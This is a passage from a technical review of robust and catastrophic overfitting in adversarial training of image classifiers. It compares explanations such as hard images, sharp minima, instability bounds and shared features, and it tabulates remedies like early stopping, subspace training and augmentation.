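In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung describe a more specific mechanism. They trained 60 networks of the same type, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each, and took every network from the epoch with its highest robust accuracy. They call a training image unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it. The number of such images depended strongly on the type of network:

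| Network | Unlearnable images out of 50,000 |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1,697 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 1,559 |

This is compatible with the finding of Liu and colleagues that the type of network hardly affects an image's difficulty, because they measured difficulty as a rank within the training set. A larger network can fit more of the images while their order of difficulty stays the same.

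Lee and Chung analyse a small two-layer network and two useful patterns, one of which the network cannot represent. The loss stays high on images that contain only the pattern it cannot represent, so training continues to change the weights. Only the random noise in each of these images is left to fit, so the network memorises it. The memorised noise eventually outweighs the useful pattern the network learned, and robustness on new images falls.

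In distillation, one network (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher). In their experiments, a teacher taken from its best epoch reduced the student's robust overfitting, while a teacher taken from its last epoch made it worse. According to the theory, this depends on how confident the teacher's predictions are on the unlearnable images, because uncertain predictions don't push the student to memorise them.

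However, the number of unlearnable images does not predict the size of the decline. A ResNet-18 has three times as many as a Wide ResNet-28-10, yet a PreAct ResNet-18 lost about 7 points of robust accuracy in a replication, while the Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues lost 8.2 under a similar 200-epoch schedule. The wider network may be better at memorising its smaller number of unlearnable images. The theory also assumes that the number of unlearnable images is at most of the order of $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs in each part of an image, but a ResNet-18 has thousands.

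### Images with a small loss

Other work disagrees about which images cause robust overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) supports the view that hard images are responsible. Dong and colleagues found that a network can memorise attacked images even when the labels are completely random, and they link robust overfitting to memorising labels that fit the images poorly.

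Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, removed groups of images from training according to their loss under attack. They concluded that some small-loss images cause the decline in test robustness when the attack is strong. Their remedy raises the loss on these images and leaves the large-loss images alone.

Part of the conflict may come from when the loss is measured. Liu and colleagues average it over all of training, whereas Yu and colleagues use its current value. A hard image that the network has memorised has a high average loss but a small current loss, so the two papers could be describing the same images at different stages. This would not explain the results for images that are easy throughout training. Their current loss is also small, but training on the 10,000 easiest images caused no decline in test robustness. Sorting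 the images from one training run by both measures would show how many of those with a high average loss also have a small current loss.

### Sharp minima

Other explanations concern the loss as a function of the weights. This loss surface is flat where small changes to the weights barely change the loss, and sharp where they raise it quickly. The usual argument for flatness is that the loss surface for test images is shifted slightly from the one for training images, and this shift can raise the loss much more in a sharp region than in a flat one.

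Write $L_{\text{rob}}(w)$ for the loss on attacked training images with weights $w$. Sharpness is the average or the largest value of

$$L_{\text{rob}}(w+v) - L_{\text{rob}}(w)$$

over small changes $v$ to the weights. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, recomputed the attack as they moved the weights away from a trained network. They found that networks with sharper surfaces had larger robust generalization gaps. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured both the average and the worst case. Flatness fell considerably during robust overfitting, so stopping early selects a flatter network.

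Sharpness therefore changes when test robustness starts to fall, whereas the number of training images stays fixed. But sharpness could be a result of memorisation rather than its cause, since fitting unusual images very closely may require precisely tuned weights. Wu and colleagues also trained networks to withstand changes to their weights, which improved robustness on test images. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but such training also makes individual images harder to fit, so it does not separate the two explanations. Sharpness is also hard to measure, because in a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves every output unchanged but can change the measured sharpness.

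### The learner outpaces the attack

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang et al., 2023) attributes the decline in test robustness after a cut in the learning rate to an imbalance between the attack and the weight updates. At a high learning rate, the weights move too coarsely to fit the details of individual attacked images. After the cut, the network can memorise those details, but the attack is no stronger than before. The network then learns patterns that help on the attacked training images but are not robust on new ones.

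This fits the training log of Rice and colleagues, in which accuracy on attacked training images rose fastest right after the learning rate cut. Test accuracy also rose at first, so the smaller updates initially taught the network something useful. Liu and colleagues observed that networks learn easy images before hard ones, which would explain why the benefit came before the harm.

Wang and colleagues also found that strengthening the attack or limiting the learner's ability to memorise reduced robust overfitting. The first result can be consistent with the more severe decline that Wei and colleagues saw at larger radii, because the interventions differ. Using a larger radius from the start changes the whole training problem, including how many images the network finds hard, whereas Wang and colleagues strengthened the attack to restore a balance lost after the learning-rate cut.

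### Instability of the training process

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) derives a gap between training and test robustness that grows with training time. The method compares two training runs that make the same random choices but use training sets that differ in one image. If the two runs end with similar weights, no single image had much influence, and the network should do about as well on new images as on its training images.

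In ordinary training, the gradient of the loss changes gradually with the weights. Under attack this is no longer true, because a tiny change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient then jumps. For two sets of weights, Xiao and colleagues bound the difference between the gradients of the attacked loss $h$ by

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1) - \nabla h(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; \beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + \eta, \qquad \eta = 2L_z\varepsilon$$

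The constant $L_z$ limits how quickly the weight gradient changes with the image, and $\beta$ limits how quickly it changes with the weights. The jump $\eta$ is proportional to the radius and does not disappear when the two sets of weights are almost equal.

The bound follows by adding up the effect of each update:

1. When both runs process the same image, an update with learning rate $\alpha$ can push their weights apart by up to $\alpha\eta$. For a smooth convex loss without an attack, the distance would not grow.
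2. With $n$ images, the runs reach the image that differs about once in every $n$ updates. The distance can then grow by up to $2\alpha L$, where $L$ limits the size of the gradient.
3. After $T$ updates, the expected distance is at most $\alpha T(\eta + 2L/n)$, and the gap in the loss is at most $L$ times this distance.

The first step adds the term $L\eta\alpha T$, which grows with training time and with the radius. Longer training also lowers the error that comes from stopping before the training loss is minimal. Balancing the two gives a best stopping time, where $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones:

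$$T^* = \frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta + 2L^2/n}}$$

If the attack term dominates, doubling the radius shortens the best training time by about 30%.

Xiao and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and radii from 2/255 to 10/255. As on SVHN, robust test accuracy fell without a cut in the learning rate, and it fell faster at larger radii.

The theory fits the usual learning-rate schedules badly. With a varying rate, $\alpha T$ becomes the sum of the learning rates over all updates. In the 110-epoch log of Rice and colleagues, 92% of this sum had accumulated before the learning rate was cut at epoch 60, but the gap between robust training and test accuracy opened only afterwards. A small early gap does not contradict the theory, which gives only an upper bound, but the bound allows most of the growth before the cut, when the gap was still small.

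The proof also assumes that the loss before the attack is smooth. The main version requires this loss to be convex in the weights, which is not true for neural networks. The version without convexity needs a learning rate that falls in proportion to $1/t$ at update $t$.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to several training methods. Its extra term contains $4\beta\gamma + 2L_\theta$, where $\gamma$ is the radius, $\beta$ corresponds to $L_z$, and $L_\theta$ bounds how fast the network's output changes with its weights. The $2L_\theta$ remains when the radius is zero, so this version would also predict a growing gap in ordinary training. It therefore loses the main advantage of the original bound, which reduces to the ordinary one when there is no attack.

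### A new attack for every network

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, point out that moving from training to test changes the perturbations as well as the images. Take two training sets $A$ and $B$ from the same source, and let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the networks trained on them. Let $B(\theta)$ be the images in $B$ after an attack on network $\theta$. The adversary shift is the average over such pairs of

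$$\text{loss of } \theta_A \text{ on } B(\theta_A) \;-\; \text{loss of } \theta_A \text{ on } B(\theta_B)$$

The shift can't be negative, because $B(\theta_A)$ contains the worst perturbations for $\theta_A$. Bennouna and colleagues prove that the gap in adversarial training equals the gap of ordinary training on attacked data plus this shift. The shift is large when a network has adapted to the perturbations it trained on but is vulnerable to the ones an attacker would choose on new images.

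The proof assumes that the trained network and its worst-case attack form a saddle point, meaning that neither can improve while the other stays fixed. This holds for convex losses but not in general for neural networks. The theorem also compares adversarial training with ordinary training on attacked images, so it does not prove that adversarial training has a larger gap than ordinary training on clean images. Because the theorem covers only fully trained networks, it does not describe how the gap changes during training.

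In a replication of the experiment by Rice and colleagues, the robust test accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 fell from 53.2% at its best checkpoint to 46.1% at the end of training. A loss that accounts for the difference between a finite sample and the full distribution reduced the decline to 1.8 points. This supports the idea that sampling error contributes to the decline, but the experiment did not measure the adversary shift.

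*Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) gives a more concrete picture of a network that fits its perturbations too well. It studies kernel regression, which approximates very wide neural networks, for very small perturbations. Without regularisation, adversarial training learns a function that passes through the training values and is flat at every training point, since a flat function hardly reacts to a small perturbation. The function therefore has to change faster between the points.

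Making a function flat at its training points can make it steeper between them. Suppose the training values are 0 at $t=0$ and 1 at $t=1$. A straight line through these points has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the curve $3t^2 - 2t^3$ is flat at both points but has a slope of 1.5 in the middle. In the cases Zhang and Li analyse, the unregularised solution has a larger Lipschitz constant and a larger error on new data than ordinary kernel regression. With a suitable amount of regularisation, both are smaller. If early stopping acts as regularisation, this could explain the decline in test robustness, but the theory covers only vanishingly small perturbations and does not describe how the network changes during training.

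### Learning rate, radius and amount of data

The explanations make different predictions about three things that researchers can change. Some entries below follow directly from a theorem or an experiment, and others are inferences from the proposed mechanism.

| Explanation | Cut in the learning rate | Larger radius | More training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few images | No prediction | More images required | Smaller gap |
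| Hard images | Fits the timing, but no theory of the cut | More severe decline | Depends on their difficulty and on when training stops |
| Unlearnable images | No prediction | No prediction | Depends on how many are unlearnable |
| Sharp minima | No prediction | No prediction | Smaller gap if the minimum becomes flatter |
| Learner outpaces the attack | Triggers the decline | Unclear | Should make memorising harder |
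| Instability | Slows the growth of the gap | Faster growth of the gap | No effect on the attack term |
| Adversary shift | No prediction | No shift at radius zero | Smaller shift, as the training sets become more alike |

The explanations differ most clearly on the role of the learning rate. Only Wang and colleagues' account treats the learning-rate cut as the trigger, while the stability bound predicts the opposite effect. Runs at a constant rate support Rice and colleagues' suggestion that a low rate matters, not the cut itself. A low rate lets the network fit the hard images closely, so the memorisation and imbalance accounts probably describe the same process, one in terms of the images and the other in terms of the updates.

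Adding training data distinguishes the proposed mechanisms better than changing the perturbation radius does, because several of them predict a more severe decline under a stronger attack. The attack term in the stability bound, $L\eta\alpha T$, does not depend on the number of training images $n$, so extra images should not remove it, whereas enough extra images should remove a shortage of data. The evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues took a robust Wide ResNet with 52.01% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and continued training it with additional images. Accuracy rose to 55.49% after five epochs, but they report that performance then starts to decay.

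The number of training images does not by itself determine how much robustness a network loses. The networks of Rice and colleagues lost far more robustness on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has more than a million training images. But ImageNet has only about 1,300 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and its classes are harder to tell apart.

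## Where the two failures meet

Single-step training can end in either failure, depending on the attack step size and the length of training, so it is a good setting for testing whether catastrophic and robust overfitting are separate problems or severe and mild forms of the same one. Three research groups have looked for something the two failures share, and two of them derived a remedy and tested it on both.

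### One recipe with two outcomes

Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM but used their own 200-epoch schedule. At a radius of 8/255 and the recommended step of 10/255, the network eventually collapsed. A step of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but test accuracy under PGD still declined:

| FGSM run | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, final |
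|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, step 7/255 | 46.3% | 40.2% | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 70.8% | 68.4% | 89.5% | 90.1% |

A step short enough to prevent the collapse had little effect on the slow decline, which suggests that the decline is not a mild form of the collapse. The network still lost 6.1 points, compared with the 7 to 8 points that PGD-10 training loses at this radius. With the $\ell_2$ limit, the decline was 2.4 points with FGSM and 2.7 with PGD. Rice and colleagues conclude that the decline concerns how well robustness carries over to new images, not the strength of the training attack.

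The table covers only test images, so FGSM could still have become slightly less effective during the 7/255 run without failing outright, which would account for a small part of the 6.1 points.

A shorter run avoided both failures. With a cyclic schedule, 50 epochs of FGSM training ended at 46.8%, about the same as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. The number of epochs had to be chosen carefully, because shorter runs left the network undertrained and longer ones brought back the decline.

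Rice and colleagues do not say which network they used for the FGSM runs. Their general rule for CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ limit implies a Wide ResNet with width factor 10, but a PreAct ResNet-18 is also plausible because 46.3% is close to the 46.06% that Wong and colleagues measured on that network under a stronger PGD test. The choice of network affects the comparison with PGD-10 training, whose best checkpoint had robust accuracy 10.5 points higher on the Wide ResNet and 7.0 points higher on the PreAct ResNet-18. It does not affect the decline, since both figures come from the same run.

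### How many attack steps prevent a collapse

In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) tested how many steps the training attack needs. They trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 with plain FGSM and with PGD of two, four and eight steps, and measured test accuracy under PGD-7 after every epoch. FGSM training collapsed on both datasets, at epoch 19 on CIFAR-10. None of the PGD runs collapsed, and more steps gave higher accuracy.

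Two steps were thus enough at this radius, though they required three gradient computations per weight update instead of two. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra step, because the PGD runs also used a random start and PGD-2 moved 4/255 per step where FGSM moved 8/255.

Wang and colleagues report avoiding the collapse with a multi-step attack in only one epoch out of three. They rotated between an epoch on clean images blended in pairs, an epoch on random-start FGSM images and an epoch on PGD images. With a two-step PGD attack, this schedule averages $(1+2+3)/3 = 2$ gradient computations per update, the same as FGSM training.

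Single-step training does not always collapse, even in long runs. Li and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with several single-step methods on the 200-epoch schedule and tested it under PGD-50:

| Single-step method | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 39.95% | 0.00% | 17.84% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with the gradient-alignment penalty | 42.16% | 0.02% | 23.80% | 15.60% |
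| Guided adversarial training | 50.03% | 41.37% | 23.12% | 20.40% |
| Free adversarial training | 47.30% | 47.00% | 23.50% | 22.93% |

Guided adversarial training adds a loss term that gives the one-step attack a better direction. It is a second example of a one-step method that declined slowly without collapsing. It lost 8.7 points on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 8.3 points that PGD-10 training lost in the same study.

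Free adversarial training processes each batch several times in a row (eight in this case), reusing the perturbation and updating both it and the weights on every backward pass. Its accuracy hardly changed after the peak on either dataset. With the gradient-alignment penalty, accuracy collapsed on CIFAR-10 and fell by 8.2 points on CIFAR-100. The best and final figures alone can't show whether the CIFAR-100 drop was gradual or sudden.

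Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that random-start FGSM works up to a radius of 11/255 without the clipping step, compared with 8/255 with it. At 8/255, leaving out clipping also raised accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 43.57% to 47.56%. Without clipping, some pixel changes exceed the nominal radius, so part of the gain may come from training against larger perturbations.

Multi-step training can withstand larger radii. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, its robustness declined slowly at 12/255 and 16/255 but did not collapse. None of these experiments combines a two- or three-step attack with a radius above 8/255, where such a short attack is more likely to fail, so they do not establish a number of steps that is safe at every radius. The collapse is not specific to FGSM, since one-step DeepFool also causes it.

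### Over-memorised training images

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, propose that catastrophic, robust and ordinary overfitting all come from the way networks memorise certain training images. They began with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where the share of training images with a loss below 0.2 suddenly rose by 20 percentage points shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. A loss of 0.2 means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 82%.

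They then left different groups of these images out of the rest of training:

| Images left out after the cut | Final test error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.84% |
| All images with a small loss | 4.63% |
| Only those with a small loss before the cut | 5.57% |
| Only those whose loss became small after the cut | 4.42% |

The newly easy images therefore seemed to cause the harm. The network also remembered them unusually well, since their loss rose by only about 0.01 after they left the training set. Lin and colleagues call this combination of sudden confidence and lasting memory over-memorization. Leaving out all the small-loss images lowered test error by only 0.21 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 over three seeds.

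In adversarial training, the network's confidence jumped similarly at the onset of catastrophic and robust overfitting, both on attacked training images and on their clean versions, which it had never trained on. Ranking the images by clean loss and by loss under attack gave high-confidence groups that overlapped by about 90%. Clean loss can therefore be used to identify the images that the network has over-memorised under attack.

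Their remedy starts after a warm-up period and applies to every image whose clean loss is below a threshold. One version leaves these images out of the update. The other distorts them with standard image augmentations, trying several times until the loss is above the threshold. The results on CIFAR-10, at the final checkpoint, were:

| Training attack | Treatment | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
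| PGD-10 | None | 45.16% | 42.70% |
| PGD-10 | Leave out small-loss images | 52.52% | 32.90% |
| PGD-10 | RandAugment on all images | 47.84% | 44.27% |
| PGD-10 | Repeated RandAugment on small-loss images | 50.39% | 46.62% |
| FGSM, random start | None | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | Leave out small-loss images | 47.09% | 17.10% |
| FGSM, random start | RandAugment on all images | 0.00% | 0.00% |
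| FGSM, random start | Repeated RandAugment on small-loss images | 50.10% | 42.53% |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, such as rotations and colour changes. Applying it repeatedly to the small-loss images helped with both failures, which is the best evidence for the theory. Using AugMix, a different augmentation method, also prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under PGD-20 was still 0.00%.

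Leaving the images out is the more direct test. In PGD-10 training, it reduced the decline in accuracy under PGD-20 but made the decline under AutoAttack almost twice as large. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 42.87% at the best checkpoint to 32.90% at the end, compared with a fall from 48.02% to 42.70% when the images were kept. Much of the apparent gain under PGD-20 was probably gradient masking.

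The thresholds also make the theory harder to test. In ordinary training the loss threshold is 0.2, but on CIFAR-10 it is 1.5 for PGD-10 and 2.0 for FGSM, which correspond to probabilities of 22% and 14% for the correct label. For FGSM on CIFAR-100 it is 4.6, or 1%, the same as guessing at random among the 100 classes. The remedy therefore applies to nearly every image the network has begun to learn, not only to those it has memorised. Applying the same repeated augmentation to randomly chosen images would show whether the selection matters.

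Over-memorisation also does not explain why only the collapse shows up on training images. Confidence may jump during a collapse simply because FGSM no longer makes images harder to classify. The theory still needs a separate explanation for FGSM's failure, and Lin and colleagues leave the underlying mechanism open. Lin's 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, which includes this work, presents over-memorisation as behaviour common to all three kinds of overfitting but attributes the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples and pseudo-robust shortcuts.

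### Growing gradients and training in a subspace

Li and colleagues looked at how strongly each image affects the weights. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on attacked image $i$ with respect to the weights. An update follows the average of these gradients over a batch of $n$ images, and the length of the average can never exceed the average length:

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|g_i\|$$

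The left side can be small because every gradient is small or because large gradients cancel. For example, gradients of +10 and −10 in the same weight average to zero even though each image alone would change that weight a lot.

Li and colleagues tracked the right side on a fixed batch of 256 training images. In random-start FGSM training, it stayed almost constant until epoch 64, then rose sharply as accuracy under PGD-20 fell to zero. In PGD-10 training, it also rose sharply as robust validation accuracy began to decline. They interpret these rises as the end of a balance between images, after which the network fits the label of each image separately.

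To keep the gradients small, they restricted the directions in which the weights can move:

1. Train normally and save the weights twice per epoch, stopping before the failure begins.
2. Subtract the average of the saved weights and find the main directions in which they varied, 80 for FGSM and 120 for PGD-10 on CIFAR-10.
3. Return to the initial weights and train for 40 epochs at a constant learning rate, keeping only the part of each update that lies in those directions.

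If the columns of $P$ are the chosen directions, $\bar g$ is the batch gradient and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the update is

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha\,P P^{\top} \bar g$$

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but in this subspace only 80 or 120 numbers can change. CIFAR-10 test accuracy under PGD-50 was as follows:

| Training attack | All weights free, best | All weights free, final | Subspace, best | Subspace, final |
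|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 39.95% | 0.00% | 48.22% | 47.88% |
| Guided adversarial training | 50.03% | 41.37% | 51.15% | 50.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.79% | 42.51% | 52.48% | 52.01% |

Restricting training to the subspace almost eliminated both catastrophic and robust overfitting. The result held under AutoAttack, with final accuracies of 43.89% for FGSM training and 47.88% for PGD-10 training. FGSM training in the subspace also remained stable at a radius of 16/255 and a step of 20/255, far beyond the usual limits, and the network reached 51.22% accuracy under PGD-50 at the standard test radius of 8/255.

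This intervention gives the strongest evidence for a link between the failures, because the same change to training prevented both. It shows that both depend on the weights being free to move in many directions. It does not show that large gradients are the cause, since the restriction limits the weights and the smaller gradients could be a by-product. A network with only 80 adjustable numbers also has little room to memorise 45,000 training images, so memorisation could explain the result equally well. A more specific test would limit the size of each image's gradient while letting the weights move in any direction.

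The choice of checkpoints matters too, because the subspace comes from a period when the network was still robust and may exclude the directions that lead to failure. For PGD-10, sampling stops at epoch 100, when the learning rate is first cut. For FGSM, it covers 65 epochs, and the collapse in the plotted run occurred at about that point.

Gradient growth accompanies both failures, so it does not distinguish them. It also does not explain why strong attacks succeed on the training images after catastrophic overfitting but keep failing on them during robust overfitting.

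### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the loss of features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They argue that a network learns these features early, along with features specific to one class. But a shared feature also raises the score of the wrong class, and training with a single correct label penalises this. Once the training loss is low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to rely less on shared features.

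To measure this, they look at the last layer of the network, which computes the score of class $i$ as a weighted sum of features $g_1, \dots, g_n$ with weights $W_{i1}, \dots, W_{in}$. The terms of this sum form a vector that records how much each feature contributes:

$$A_i = \big(g_1 W_{i1},\; \dots,\; g_n W_{in}\big)$$

They average this vector over the attacked test images of class $i$ and add up the positive cosine similarities between classes:

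$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j} \max\big(\cos(A_i, A_j),\, 0\big)$$

With ten classes there are 90 terms, so the class attribution similarity (CAS) can be at most 90. In multi-step training on CIFAR-10, it rose until the best checkpoint and then fell:

| Training radius | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS, best checkpoint | CAS, final | Robust test accuracy, best | Robust test accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
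| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the average similarity between two classes was 0.28 at the best checkpoint and 0.10 at the end of training. In single-step training, the average fell to 0.02 after the collapse, for a CAS of 2.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is also a mechanism of catastrophic overfitting.

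They support the argument with a simplified model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. An image's own feature has a value $a$ and its two shared features have values $b$ and $c$, all drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The features that do not belong to its class are zero. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to class-specific features and $w_2$ to shared ones, so the correct class leads its rivals by $w_1 a + w_2 b$ and $w_1 a + w_2 c$. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can reduce each lead by $2\varepsilon(w_1+w_2)$. The smaller lead is then

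$$w_1\,(a-2\varepsilon) + w_2\,\big(\min(b,c)-2\varepsilon\big)$$

The smaller of $b$ and $c$ is $\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average. Training on this lead, with a penalty on large weights, therefore keeps the shared features only if

$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

but keeps the class-specific ones up to $\varepsilon = \mu/2$. With $\mu = \sigma = 1$, the limits are 0.22 and 0.5.

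Wei and colleagues also prove that increasing $w_2$, up to $w_1$, makes the correct class more likely to outscore a given rival under attack, and they infer that training discards features that would have helped. But a correct classification requires outscoring both rivals at once. A small increase in $w_2$ from 0 makes that more likely only if $\min(b,c)$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$ on average, which is also the condition under which training keeps the shared features. The model therefore shows that stronger attacks make shared features less useful, but not that training discards them too soon.

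Some experimental evidence supports the theory for robust overfitting. With distillation, CAS was similar at the best and final checkpoints, and the decline was much smaller. But softer labels also discourage memorisation, so these results do not establish that shared features are the cause.

For catastrophic overfitting, Wei and colleagues measured CAS but did not intervene on it. Their theory predicts that softer labels help preserve shared features, yet Pan's plain FGSM runs all collapsed despite strong label smoothing. The fall in CAS may also be a consequence of the collapse, because ordinarily trained networks have much lower CAS than adversarially trained ones, and training after a collapse is close to ordinary training.

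The theory explains why robust overfitting does not show up on training images, since class-specific features and memorised details can fit those images well and still fail on new ones. It does not explain why a network would lose its robustness on the training images.

### The case for a common cause

The best argument for a common cause is that a network can fit the attacked images it trains on without becoming robust to other attacked images. In PGD-10 training, these are mostly perturbations of new images, because the attack leaves few stronger perturbations of the training images to find. In FGSM training, they can also be stronger perturbations of the training images. This would explain why only catastrophic overfitting is visible on training data, and why restricting the weights to a subspace prevents both failures. It is still unclear why FGSM training suddenly stops working.

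The two failures also respond differently to learning-rate cuts. Robust overfitting often begins after a cut from 0.1 to 0.01, but the same cut delayed catastrophic overfitting in Li and colleagues' FGSM run. If both failures were simply the result of fitting the training data too closely, the cut should have made catastrophic overfitting start earlier, because it makes close fitting easier.

The two failures also respond differently to the perturbation radius. FGSM training goes from stable to collapsed when the radius increases by a few 255ths. In Wei and colleagues' multi-step runs, doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the decline in robust accuracy from 5.3 to 3.2 points, but as a share of the best accuracy the decline hardly changed, from 11% to 10%. Both failures may require the ability to fit the training inputs, but different conditions trigger them.

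## Which remedies act on which failure

Most remedies act on only one of the two failures. Changing the training attack can prevent or delay catastrophic overfitting but does not stop robust overfitting. Regularisation and extra data reduce robust overfitting, but ordinary versions of them did not prevent catastrophic overfitting in the few tests of single-step training.

The figures below are test accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD unless the entry names AutoAttack. "Not measured" means the entry's experiments did not test for that failure.

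| Remedy | What it changes | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping when PGD accuracy on a training batch drops | Length of training | Plain FGSM keeps 38.86% instead of 0.00% | No effect |
| Choosing a checkpoint by PGD accuracy on validation images | Weights that are kept | Reveals a collapse | Keeps 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at the best checkpoint |
| More attack steps | Training attack | No collapse with two or more steps | Decline of 7 to 8 points with PGD-10 |
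| Smaller FGSM step (7/255) | Training attack | No collapse in 200 epochs | Decline of 6.1 points |
| Added noise (N-FGSM) | Training attack | 47.77% under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint | Not measured |
| Gradient-alignment penalty (GradAlign) | Loss | No collapse in short runs, collapse in a 200-epoch run | Loss of 8.2 points on CIFAR-100, possibly a sudden one |
| Weight decay | Size of the weights | Did not prevent collapse at 16/255 | Decline of 5.0 or 8.8 points |
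| Cutout and mixup | Training images | Not measured | Declines of 2.1 and 2.8 points |
| Unlabelled images | Amount of data | Not measured | No clear decline, but large swings |
| Weight averaging | Weights used for testing | Average stayed robust in 7 of 11 collapsed runs | AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training rises from 44.33% to 50.49%, decline not measured |
| Resetting the weights to their average | Weights during training | 50.45% under AutoAttack with one method, 38.34% with plain FGSM | Not measured |
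| Training in a subspace | Directions in which weights can move | No collapse | Decline of 0.5 points |
| Repeated augmentation of over-memorised images | Training images | 42.53% under AutoAttack instead of 0.00% | 46.62% under AutoAttack instead of 42.70% |

Subspace training and repeated augmentation are the only remedies here that reduced both failures within a single study. The evidence that weight averaging reduces both is less direct.

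### Two kinds of early stopping

Wong and colleagues look for a collapse at the end of each epoch. They run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stop if accuracy suddenly drops, keeping the network from before the collapse. The check takes five gradient computations, compared with almost 800 for an epoch of FGSM training. It rescued two versions of FGSM that otherwise ended with no robustness:

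| FGSM version | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start, step 8/255 | All 30 epochs | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 minutes |
| Zero start, step 8/255 | Stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 minutes |
| Random start, step 16/255 | All 30 epochs | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 minutes |
| Random start, step 16/255 | Stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 minutes |

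Judging by their training times, the networks rescued by early stopping trained only until about epochs 19 and 22, when the learning rate was still around half its maximum or higher. Stopping this early probably explains their low clean accuracy. FGSM with a random start and a step of 10/255 did not collapse and was more accurate on both clean and attacked images, so preventing the collapse worked better than stopping training before it.

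If training stops at the collapse, the network's quality depends on when the collapse comes. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained networks using random-start FGSM with 25 seeds on a 100-epoch schedule that cut the learning rate at epochs 50 and 75. They stopped each run when it collapsed, and none got past epoch 70. Networks that collapsed before the first cut were worse than those from the usual 30-epoch cyclic schedule, while those that collapsed after it were consistently better.

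Rice and colleagues use early stopping against robust overfitting, the slow decline in robust test accuracy. They measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images and keep the checkpoint with the highest value. Its clean accuracy was 81.8%, the same as that of the checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 0.2 points lower. Early stopping sacrifices little accuracy because robust test accuracy peaks after the first learning-rate cut, when the network has already made most of its gains from training.

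The training-batch check can't replace the validation set because robust overfitting does not lower accuracy on attacked training images.

Whether a validation set can replace the training-batch check depends on the validation attack. Rice and colleagues validate with the same PGD-10 attack they train with. Training and validating with FGSM in the same way would favour a collapsed network, because its FGSM accuracy rises on new images too. Validating with PGD reveals both failures, but a drop in validation accuracy alone does not show which one occurred. It also takes more computation. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images after every epoch adds about 2% to the gradient computations of PGD-10 training but about 10% to those of FGSM training.

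### Noise and gradient alignment

Using more attack steps prevents catastrophic overfitting but takes much more computation, while a smaller FGSM step prevents it with no extra computation. In both cases, robust test accuracy still declined over 200 epochs. Two other well-known remedies, N-FGSM and GradAlign, are designed to keep a one-step attack effective without shortening its step.

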